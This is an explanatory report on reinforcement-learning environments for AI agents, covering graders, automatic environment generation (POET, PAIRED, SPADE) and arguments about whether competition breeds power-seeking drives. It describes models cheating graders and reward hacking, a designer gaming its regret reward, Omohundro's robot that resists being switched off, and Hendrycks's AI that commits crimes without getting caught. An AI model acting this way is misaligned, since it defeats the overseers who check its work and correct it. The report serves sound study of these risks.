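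In Go, a defender that could beat every earlier attacker still lost to new ones, so the final result calls for some caution. Xiaomi keeps auditing the model's attempts during training, since an improved model may find shortcuts that the hack agent missed, and it sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. It also trained the model on corrected versions of earlier attempts where it cheated, in which the model notices the faulty reasoning and goes back to the task.

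Even a very simple program can exploit an environment that reveals its answers. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model must work out why an AI training job went wrong. In an early version, information attached to the prompts gave away the answers, and a program that only searched for keywords got a perfect 1.000. After repairs, the same program scored 0.296. A mid-range language model scored 0.676, within the builder's target of 0.60 to 0.75.

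Security tasks need an especially exact grader. In one kind of task, Xiaomi's model must find an input that triggers a particular known bug. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a grader that accepted any crash would also reward inputs that trigger other bugs. Xiaomi's grader accepts only crashes of the right type in the right place in the code.

Many tasks have no test as precise as this. It is hard to measure whether a web page looks good or a report is clear, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides the graders from the model during training and withdraws any environment where the judge's scores start to diverge from a separate check. Plato checks how an agent reached its result, including whether it followed the rules.

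Technical failures can also produce bad feedback, even when the model doesn't cheat. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint by writing code. A painting scored zero whenever the drawing software timed out or the scorer was unavailable, so paintings that had never been judged were treated as bad. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the group.

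Even a widely used set of tasks can contain many faults. Developers long compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug fixes that human reviewers had checked. OpenAI stopped using it after an audit of 138 of its tasks found material problems in 59.4%, according to 虎嗅网. That sample may not represent the whole collection, but hastily made tasks are unlikely to be better than these reviewed ones.

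### What has changed since 2019

A language model starts RL with knowledge from text that the hide-and-seek agents lacked. This knowledge helps it sometimes succeed at long tasks, so the algorithm has something to reinforce even when rewards are sparse. Xiaomi adds a stage between ordinary text training and RL in which the model learns from examples of agents at work, so that it will find more successful approaches when RL begins.

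The choice of tasks has also changed. Researchers on the earlier projects picked games because they were rich, took little compute to simulate and were easy to score, and hoped that general abilities would follow. One founder told Barber and Denain that today's buyers care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which favours expense reports and customer databases over hide-and-seek. The "problem problem" has changed too, because companies in 2026 have many jobs they want agents to do but too few good environments to train them in.

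Most of these tasks involve a single agent. The websites and spreadsheets don't adapt to the model, so they can't create an autocurriculum. Developers are increasingly interested in tasks where the model talks with a user over many turns, but the user wants help and isn't competing with the model. Xiaomi's grading of visual design involves a little competition. A judge compares several of the model's attempts at the same web page and rewards the better ones, so the standard rises as the model improves, much as it does in self-play. But the attempts don't interact, and none can create a problem for another to solve. Researchers have begun to bring back richer forms of self-play with language models, along with environments that other models generate.

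### Does practice in one field help in another?

The size of the shortage depends largely on how well skills transfer from one kind of work to another. If practice at coding also made models good at accounting, companies would need far fewer environments than if they had to build a set for every occupation.

Xiaomi used RL to train its larger model on coding, office workflows, visual work and security. The model improved at all four, and its score on the coding test DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The results show that one model can improve in several fields at once, but because the training covered all four, it's unclear how much each field helped the others.

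There is somewhat better reason to expect transfer between *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage what it sees. A model trained in only one harness may depend on that harness's quirks. Xiaomi therefore varied the harness as well as the task, and reports that this improved generalisation. This transfer is modest, though, because the tools change but the model still does the kind of work it was trained on.

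The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that language models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans. Strategies such as breaking a problem into parts or checking an intermediate result ought to be useful almost anywhere. But a founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

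Small changes to a task can also greatly affect how often agents succeed. In a calendar environment built by the data company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% of the time when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language. The agents could evidently use the calendars but often couldn't work out which one the user meant.

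In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. Some models left out required changes or relied on information that later documents had replaced. Wu expects training data to become more specialised by industry, and Halluminate sells such data. The low scores show that the models' existing training was not enough for this work, but the test did not measure how much their coding practice had helped.

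AI companies pay for simulated banks and personnel departments, which also suggests that coding practice alone isn't enough. But they might buy these even if skills transferred well between fields, because direct practice could still be quicker. A clean test would leave one field, such as accounting, out of RL and measure how much training on the others improves performance in that field. XLand's researchers could hold out whole games because they controlled every task their agents had seen. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models because the companies seldom disclose what they trained on.

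## Can environments be generated automatically?

Researchers have tried to relieve the shortage of environments by having programs build them. A program can easily produce many mazes by placing walls at random, but random layouts seldom teach an agent much, and some have no solution. A generator therefore needs a measure of which environments are worth making, and in 2019 Clune admitted not knowing what that measure should be. Most attempts, including one that Clune worked on, try to favour environments that an agent can learn from at its current skill level.

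### Obstacle courses paired with walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, matched simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses made of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

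1. Copy some courses whose walkers already score 200 or more, and change the obstacles slightly at random. Keep a new course only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and give priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. Train each walker a little more on its own course.
3. Try walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than a course's own walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

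In one run, the first walker learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. After 400 rounds, POET made a version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. In round 1,175, POET tried this copy on the original flat course, a step that a curriculum moving only from easy courses to hard ones would not include. The copy replaced the crouching walker there and went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

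About half of the nearly 19,000 replacement attempts in each main run succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. They also trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had made and solved. The best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. Walkers that practised on a planned series of increasingly hard courses did better, but still failed on the harder targets.

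These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it happened to solve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. POET also had only a few types of obstacle to rearrange. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

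### Rewarding a designer for regret

POET generates many courses, tests walkers on them and discards those that miss a hand-picked range of scores. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, criticised this as a waste of computation and trained the designer instead. In their method, PAIRED, developers leave some features of an environment open, such as the positions of a maze's walls. A neural network, the designer, fills them in. The learner and a second agent then both attempt the maze, and the designer's reward is

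regret = U(second agent) − U(learner)

where U is an agent's score. Strictly, regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, and the second agent stands in for that policy. It shares the designer's reward, while the learner receives the opposite.

Suppose a learner earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with less for slower routes, and 0 for failing. The table gives invented average scores for four mazes. A plain adversary is a designer rewarded only for making the learner score badly.

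| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret | Plain adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy: an open room | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| At the edge of ability: one detour | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Much harder: a long maze | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The plain adversary gets its highest reward from the impossible maze, which teaches the learner nothing. When the reward is regret, the impossible maze gives the designer zero because the second agent fails too, and the easy maze gives zero because both agents solve it. The maze with one detour gives a higher reward than the long one because the second agent solves it faster, so regret is highest for the easiest maze that the learner usually fails. Once the learner can score 0.70 there, regret falls to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice. This produces a curriculum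 without the hand-chosen difficulty threshold that XLand's designers had to set.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's learners did best but still failed most of the time. On a maze called Labyrinth, they succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners trained against a plain adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. On another maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in 0%.

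They also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the learner's policy minimises the largest regret that any maze could produce, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one. The method also depends on the second agent's skill, because the designer gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve yet, just as it gets none for an impossible maze.

### Novel and learnable

Regret can be used to pick useful mazes, but a maze designer guided by it still produces only mazes. Researchers who hoped for an endless process needed to define it. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed that a system is open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the artefacts it produces are both novel and learnable. An artefact could be a maze, an agent's policy or a scientific theory.

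The observer looks at artefacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. There is always something harder to predict further ahead.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

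A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer can learn how often each shade appears and then has nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, each change is a surprise, but the second condition fails because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it and a far more knowledgeable alien may find nothing new in it. AlphaGo's successive policies are open-ended for human observers, although they concern only one game. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, XLand's later agent, was open-ended for about a month of training, after which its novelty began to level off. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can handle every terrain its settings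 allow. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in it.

They also claim that open-endedness is essential to any superhuman AI, because such a system would have to create, test and refine knowledge that people don't yet have. They doubt that it could learn to do this from existing text alone, because people rarely record in enough detail how ideas and inventions develop. They concede that a suitable dataset could exist in principle, but think nobody could efficiently collect it in advance.

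This is a good argument that a superhuman AI must be able to make discoveries. It gives less support to any particular way of building one, since a system might make its discoveries through experiments in the real world without training in generated environments. The definition also only partly answers Clune's question, because what counts as interesting depends on what the observer chooses to predict. Somebody still has to make that choice, as OpenAI's researchers did for their curious hide-and-seek agents.

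### Worlds produced by neural networks

A neural network can generate the whole world instead of drawing on a short list of obstacles, as POET does. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can explore. It generates each new image in response to the explorer's movements and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025 the company presented its game-playing agent SIMA 2 and tested it in worlds that Genie 3 had generated. Gemini models also set tasks and scored SIMA 2's attempts, so that the agent could improve without human demonstrations of those tasks.

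Hughes and colleagues had suggested a similar combination in 2024. They thought learned simulators and learned reward models could together supply a far larger and more realistic range of tasks than already existed.

The drawback of generated video is that no program records where every object is. XLand could check exactly whether a sphere was near a cube, but a model that judges this from images can be wrong. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a trade-off between environments written as code, which are more reliable, and environments produced by neural networks, which can vary without limit.

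Language models can also simulate the environments where software agents work, by predicting the web page or terminal output that would follow an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reports that such models can predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in some structured text games. That may not be enough for a long task. If errors were independent, the chance of simulating 100 steps without a mistake would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The survey also finds that training data for these simulators is easier to produce the further it is from reality. For example, a system called Simia produced over 90,000 steps from a handful of examples by having a language model play the user, the agent and the environment.

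### Language models that play against themselves

Other researchers have returned to self-play to supply challenges for language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The reward depended only on the result of each game. They then tested the model on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science.

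The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. Playing hide-and-seek had given the earlier agents almost no advantage on other tasks, but a language model can carry over ways of reasoning. For example, the trained model often worked through problems case by case in both the games and mathematics.

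Poker alone brought the average to 43.4%, so the variety of games mattered less than one might expect. Models with more prior training gained less. One that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the larger gains may therefore have come from drawing out abilities the models already had.

Training was also fragile. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so part of each reward reflects who moved first rather than how well the model played. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a running average of the rewards for the same player, first or second, in the same game. Without the correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before answering, and its test scores fell.

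SPIRAL still relied on games that people had invented. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set its own problems, each involving a short Python program, an input and an output. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

The same model proposes the problems and solves them. If it solves a problem in a share r̄ of its attempts, its reward for having proposed that problem is

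0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves four times gets 0.5. The formula gives the highest rewards to problems the model rarely solves, whereas the learning signal in GRPO is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters started from one program that only returned its input, and improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

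### A designer that writes whole environments

A Python puzzle ends with one answer, but agents also need environments that respond over many steps. RLVE contains 400 hand-engineered environments whose difficulty adjusts to the learner. Other projects have automated more of the work. Agent World Model (AWM) generates simulated worlds and the tools agents use in them, and AgentScaler turns thousands of real software interfaces into practice environments. The generators in these projects don't learn from the agent's progress.

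In August 2026, several of SPIRAL's researchers presented *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system whose generator does learn. *SPADE* trains one language model both to write environments as Python programs and to act in them. Each program contains the rules, the rewards and the code that checks success. The model also writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer. Regret is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average without it, so the same model with a hint replaces PAIRED's second agent. In one environment, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35.

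Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the agent's win rate is to a target range of 40% to 60%. An environment that the agent wins only with the hint can have very high regret and still score poorly on win rate.

The researchers also gave the designer mathematics and science documents to draw on, and a memory of earlier environments with high regret. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 400 rounds, each with 24 environments. They then compared its results on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles with those of copies trained on fixed sets.

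| Training environments | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by the stronger model GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |

The result supports changing the environments as the agent improves, since SPADE did better than a fixed set of environments from a stronger designer. But most of the gain was on the reasoning puzzles, the tests most similar to the generated games. On the two mathematics competitions, SPADE improved the model by only 1.3 and 0.9 points.

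In a second experiment, the designer wrote environments for using software tools. Training in them raised the model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9. The first score is from before this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adaptive designer rather than from training on tool use in general.

Envs-FORGE gives a clearer estimate of what choosing the difficulty contributes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start with 100 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and measure how often the agent passes each one. A language model then rewrites the task to make it harder, easier or simply different. The system chooses the rewrite whose predicted pass rate p has the highest value of

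exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

Suppose an agent passes a task 80% of the time. The system uses a fixed assumption that a harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 points, in this case to 55%, which gives a value of 0.97. A different task of the same difficulty would get 0.32 and an easier one 0.04, so the system requests a harder version. The rewritten task may turn out harder or easier than assumed.

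After training on 100 of these environments, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters solved 49.2% of the tasks in a terminal test, up from 40.0%. The best method that rewrote every task in the same way reached 46.8%. Adjusting the rewrite to the agent therefore added 2.4 points to the 6.8-point gain from a fixed method.

### Bad graders and shrinking variety

A generator that writes its own environments also writes their graders, so its mistakes can end up in the reward. Absolute Zero avoids much of this problem by running the code, but it accepts only programs that give the same output each time. Envs-FORGE keeps a task only if a reference solution passes its tests. In the main comparison, each method had to produce around 200 candidate tasks to get 100 acceptable ones. A passing reference solution shows that a task can be solved, but not that its tests would reject a wrong solution.

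The designer can also earn its reward in ways that don't help the agent. In SPADE's physics environments, the share that printed the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5% during training. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the environments became harder, but hiding necessary information also widens the gap between playing with a hint and without one, even if the agent learns nothing useful. The improvement on outside tests suggests that the agent did learn something from many of the environments.

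Variety is hard to maintain too. Without the documents, SPADE's designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 of its environments amounted to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents. Its average test score fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Rewarding variety directly is risky because models learn to exploit such rewards, according to another study that Liu and colleagues cite. The survey of environment engineering finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether environments are correct, but have done much less work on measuring their variety, complexity and realism.

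Even the full version of SPADE produced many environments that were too easy or too hard for the agent. Late in training, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of them. When the researchers removed both the designer's training and its memory, the agent's average score fell to 40.5, almost 10 points below the model's score before any training. Training in poor environments can therefore be worse than no training, although this experiment doesn't show which of the two changes caused the drop.

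How well a model can teach itself also depends on what it already knows. Absolute Zero's method added 5.7 points to a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters and much lower starting scores, gained only 3.2. Llama also sometimes produced reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues, who called it an "uh-oh moment".

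SPADE has a similar limit, because its designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. Hints from smaller models sometimes misled the agent and lowered its score. Documents can give a designer new subjects, but its model still has to turn them into a working environment with a fair grader.

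## Why would competition breed dangerous drives?

An agent that learns by beating others may acquire more than skill. The worry is that it would also acquire *drives*, meaning lasting tendencies to seek something, such as resources or dominance, that persist outside the situation in which the agent learned them. Pieced together from several writers, the argument has four premises:

1. Competition will produce the first generally intelligent agents.
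2. Competition rewards agents for modelling, deceiving and overpowering others, and for gathering resources.
3. Training turns what it rewards into lasting drives.
4. Agents will carry these drives over into their dealings with people.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. As an invented example, if each premise were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

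### Outwitting one's fellows

The main precedent is human evolution. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey began with a puzzle about apes, which reason impressively in the laboratory but seem to have little use for reasoning in the wild. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) recalls two months of watching gorillas, which did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying each other, which doesn't take much reasoning.

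Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence for dealing with other apes. He suggested that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. Members of a group benefit from keeping it together, but also from out-manoeuvring each other. Each has to predict how the others will react to what it does, as a chess player looks several moves ahead. If the animals that do this best have more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". He expected it to stop when social disputes took too long to resolve.

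Leibo and colleagues treat this theory as a possible example of an autocurriculum. In the version they describe, our ancestors needed intelligence to manipulate others and climb a dominance hierarchy, and their brains grew as large as anatomy allowed. The theory matters for the argument about drives because, if it is right, the same process produced both general intelligence and skill at manipulation.

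The theory is hard to test. It predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent, but Humphrey acknowledged that wolves and orang-utans might not fit, and that there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. Even if he was right about apes, rivalry might be only one of several ways to become intelligent.

### Power as a means and power as an end

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) separates two reasons why an AI might seek power: because power helps it achieve some other goal, or because it wants power for its own sake. (People might also hand power to an AI that never sought it.)

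Steve Omohundro argued early on, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources as a means to their goals. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it should try to stay on (*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro, 2016). It should also try to get more energy and computing power, because they would improve its chess.

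This argument applies even if the robot never trained against anyone, though Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives rivals a minor role. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources going in circles, and a competitor can profit from the inconsistency. Competition therefore pushes agents towards consistent, rational behaviour. But it corrects only the weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, whereas Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all its weaknesses.

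Ngo thinks the chess-robot argument applies only to agents whose goals are large enough for power to help, and who pursue power even when this leads to extreme results. He lists six abilities that make an agent goal-directed in this way: awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to distant and long-term effects, internal unity, and flexibility. Competition could strengthen several of these, because an agent does better if it can adapt its plans to an adversary and look further ahead than the adversary.

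Seeking power as an end requires less planning than seeking it as a means. An agent that has always earned reward for accumulating resources might learn to want as many as possible. Designers can easily encourage this by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. OpenAI Five, for example, earned points for gold, although gold matters in Dota only because it helps a team win.

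| | Power as a means | Power as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent seeks power | It helps with another goal | Training rewarded the agent for gaining it |
| What the agent needs | The ability to plan, and a goal that power would serve | A learned tendency, even without much planning |
| What competition contributes | Better planning | The rewards that create the tendency |
| What happens if power stops being useful | The agent stops seeking it | The agent keeps seeking it |

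People seek money and influence partly because they can see that these are useful, and partly because evolution gave them a drive for power itself. Ngo finds it hard to tell from human history how much of their behaviour comes from each. He notes that humanity took over the world without anybody planning centuries ahead. It only took many individuals each trying to expand their influence a little. Drives could therefore be dangerous even without a grand plan behind them.

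The four premises are mostly about power sought for its own sake. Omohundro's argument is about power sought as a means to other goals, so it could be right even if all four premises are wrong.

### Was rivalry necessary for general AI?

Language models became the most capable systems of 2026 with little training against rivals, which weakens the premise that competition will produce general agents. In 2020, Ngo could already imagine language models answering questions that no human can answer while having none of the six abilities, much as the human visual system does sophisticated processing without being very goal-directed. He thought training would have to select for agency, because intelligence alone would not produce it.

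But he also expected economic pressure to favour agentic AIs because they would be more useful, and companies have since trained language models to carry out long tasks. This makes power as a means more of a concern. It gives much less support to the claim about power as an end, because tasks such as fixing a bug in a charting library don't require defeating an opponent.

Language models learn about rivalry from text, which is full of bargaining, lies and wars. They can learn how people deceive each other without having to defeat an opponent, but knowing how to deceive is different from having a drive to do it.

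Competition could also act on AIs after training. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AIs as companies and armed forces copied the systems that served them best and dropped the rest. Selection requires only that some variants spread more than others, so it can happen without genes. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes that would go unnoticed. If this makes its company more money, other companies will copy it.

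This argument applies whether the AIs first learned from games or from text, so it avoids the problem with the first premise. However, it is about which AIs spread, and an AI could spread without having any drives. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps an AI spread at others' expense, whatever the AI intends, and his examples include an AI that takes over somebody's job. People also do the selecting at first, and they can reject an AI if they notice it lying to them. Hendrycks expects them to notice less and less, because companies that keep checking their AIs' work will lose out to companies that don't.

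### When cooperation pays

The claim that competition rewards dangerous drives is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where a player gains nothing by helping the other. In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders locked the ramps before the seekers could use them, a simple way of denying resources to a rival. StarCraft players have to gather resources, hide their plans and destroy the opponent's base.

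Most social life isn't zero-sum, and Humphrey's theory is less purely competitive than the "ratchet" suggests. He proposed that the main role of creative intelligence is to hold society together. A good chess player is selfish and plays only to win, he wrote, but the selfishness of social animals is usually tempered by sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to identify with a partner and partly adopt the partner's goals. OpenAI built a crude version of this into its Dota agents by giving each hero a share of its teammates' rewards. Ngo considers the overall effect of interactions among many agents very difficult to predict, because among humans they led to altruism.

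Cooperation can also be dangerous, because a team may cooperate to beat outsiders. Ngo thinks a group of AIs is more likely to act like one goal-directed agent if its members trained mainly to cooperate with each other. Competition inside the group would make it less united, but each member might learn to seek influence over the others. Training AIs to cooperate with each other also doesn't ensure that they will cooperate with people. Hendrycks points out that even selfish humans depend on other humans, while AIs might eventually not need people.

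In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview published by Filan, Ngo suggested that the environment also affects which abilities develop first. Humans are especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and much less specialised in mathematical research, because of the conditions they evolved in. Ngo hoped that AIs would surpass people at the most useful and least worrying kinds of work before they surpassed people at seeking power. By the same reasoning, an AI that trained mainly in war games might surpass people at seeking power first, which would be more dangerous.

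### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and that these processes need not have anything to do with reward. He therefore rejected the assumption that an RL agent wants reward, from which it would follow that an agent rewarded for winning wants to win.

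Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the robot's network that recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. The robot isn't thinking about the button at the time, so training doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. The robot may later find out what the button does, but pressing it would only train the robot to press it again, so a robot that cares about clearing away rubbish has a reason to leave it alone.

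One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that isn't what people mainly try to do.

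Turner's argument is about a family of algorithms that includes the one OpenAI used for Dota and hide-and-seek. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, relays an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a plausible example. It looks ahead for moves likely to win, so the rewarded result directly affects its choices. Turner has conceded that language models already know what reward is when RL begins, which makes it easier for training to strengthen thoughts about reward, but he still doubts that seeking reward will become their main aim.

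Turner's objection leaves much of the third premise intact. It gives good reason to doubt that an agent will care about its score, but he does expect agents to pursue things that went along with reward during training. In a competitive game, these include defeated opponents, captured territory and large stockpiles. Nobody can tell from the reward alone which of them an agent will pursue. A hider that earned points by staying out of sight might have learned to seek walls, distance from the seekers, or seekers that can't move, and only the last of these looks much like a drive to dominate.

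### "Win this game" and nothing wider

Perhaps the agent learns only to win a particular game. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes this objection to Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. It can't decide to steal a computer, because that isn't a chess move. OpenAI Five was limited in the same way, since it could output only Dota commands.

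The post concedes that the objection fails if the program has other actions available. Someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. This is a large concession, because open-ended worlds were meant to train agents that could do many different things.

An agent with many possible actions might still have narrow goals. In a discussion under his essay, Ngo gives the example of wanting to put a cup on a table. If this somehow required world peace, he would give up on the cup rather than start working on world peace, because the goal came with unstated assumptions about which actions were reasonable. Similarly, an AI that was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, when all it could do was think about them, may not have learned to solve them "by any means possible".

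Humans are the main evidence that goals can widen. Their ancestors lived in a fairly small world. Some people now try to influence the whole planet or the distant future, although evolution never selected humans for caring about either. Ngo thinks agents that competed in a small world might also keep trying to outcompete each other in a much larger one. Humphrey describes something similar in human reasoning. People are so used to social give-and-take that they bargain with the weather through prayer, or keep betting on red at roulette as if the wheel would eventually give in. These examples suggest that a tendency learned among other people can persist where it is useless, though they are speculative and concern habits of thought rather than drives.

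The agents of 2017 to 2021 carried over so little of what they learned that the fourth premise looks weak for most of them. Practice at building forts didn't even help the hide-and-seek agents build a different kind of shelter, and agents like that are unlikely to carry their rivalry into an office. But the researchers were trying to overcome this narrowness, and a world rich enough to make skills general might make drives general too. Ngo told Filan that developers want AIs to think abstractly and flexibly about nearly everything, but not to expand a small goal into a much larger one. Expanding a goal that way would use the same ability that makes the AI intelligent.

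Even if drives do carry over, the agent might treat people as teammates instead of opponents, as DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents did in mixed teams.

### Did the capture-the-flag agents have drives?

These agents are a hard case because their tables of internal rewards evolved during training, which raised the reward for tagging opponents.

This looks a lot like the way evolution gave animals hunger. Evolution favours animals that leave offspring, but a hungry animal seeks food. Similarly, population-based training favoured agents that won, but each agent learned from rewards for tagging, even in games it lost. Selection favoured tagging only as a means of winning, but training reinforced it for its own sake. The agents also kept tagging opponents on maps they had never seen and in games against people they had never played.

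However, the reward table affected the agent only during training. When the finished agent played against people, it received no internal rewards, and a fixed network produced all its behaviour. That network might contain nothing more than a fast reaction to seeing an opponent. The agents' other test, fetching flags without opponents, can't show whether it contains more, because there was nobody to tag.

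A better test would add harmless bystanders to the fetching task, so that tagging them wasted time and earned nothing. An agent that ignored them would have learned to tag only when it helps. If it tagged bystanders who happened to cross its path, that could be a habit. If it abandoned the flags to hunt for bystanders and found new routes to reach them, it would be seeking out targets, as the definition of a drive requires.

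Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that the agents had a strong tendency to tag opponents in one kind of game. Their training does support the second premise, since the pressure to win made attacking more rewarding. But tagging an opponent also clears the way to the flag, so even an agent that hunted bystanders might be trying to clear a path rather than to dominate.

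## Do agents trained in competition become deceptive, aggressive or power-seeking?

An agent may deceive only because deception helps it win a particular game, as tagging does in capture the flag, and not because it has a drive to deceive. A tiny version of poker illustrates the difference.

### Bluffing as arithmetic

In Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, two players use a deck containing only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 can bet one more chip or check (decline to bet). If Player 1 checks, Player 2 has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and lose the pot, or call by matching it. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

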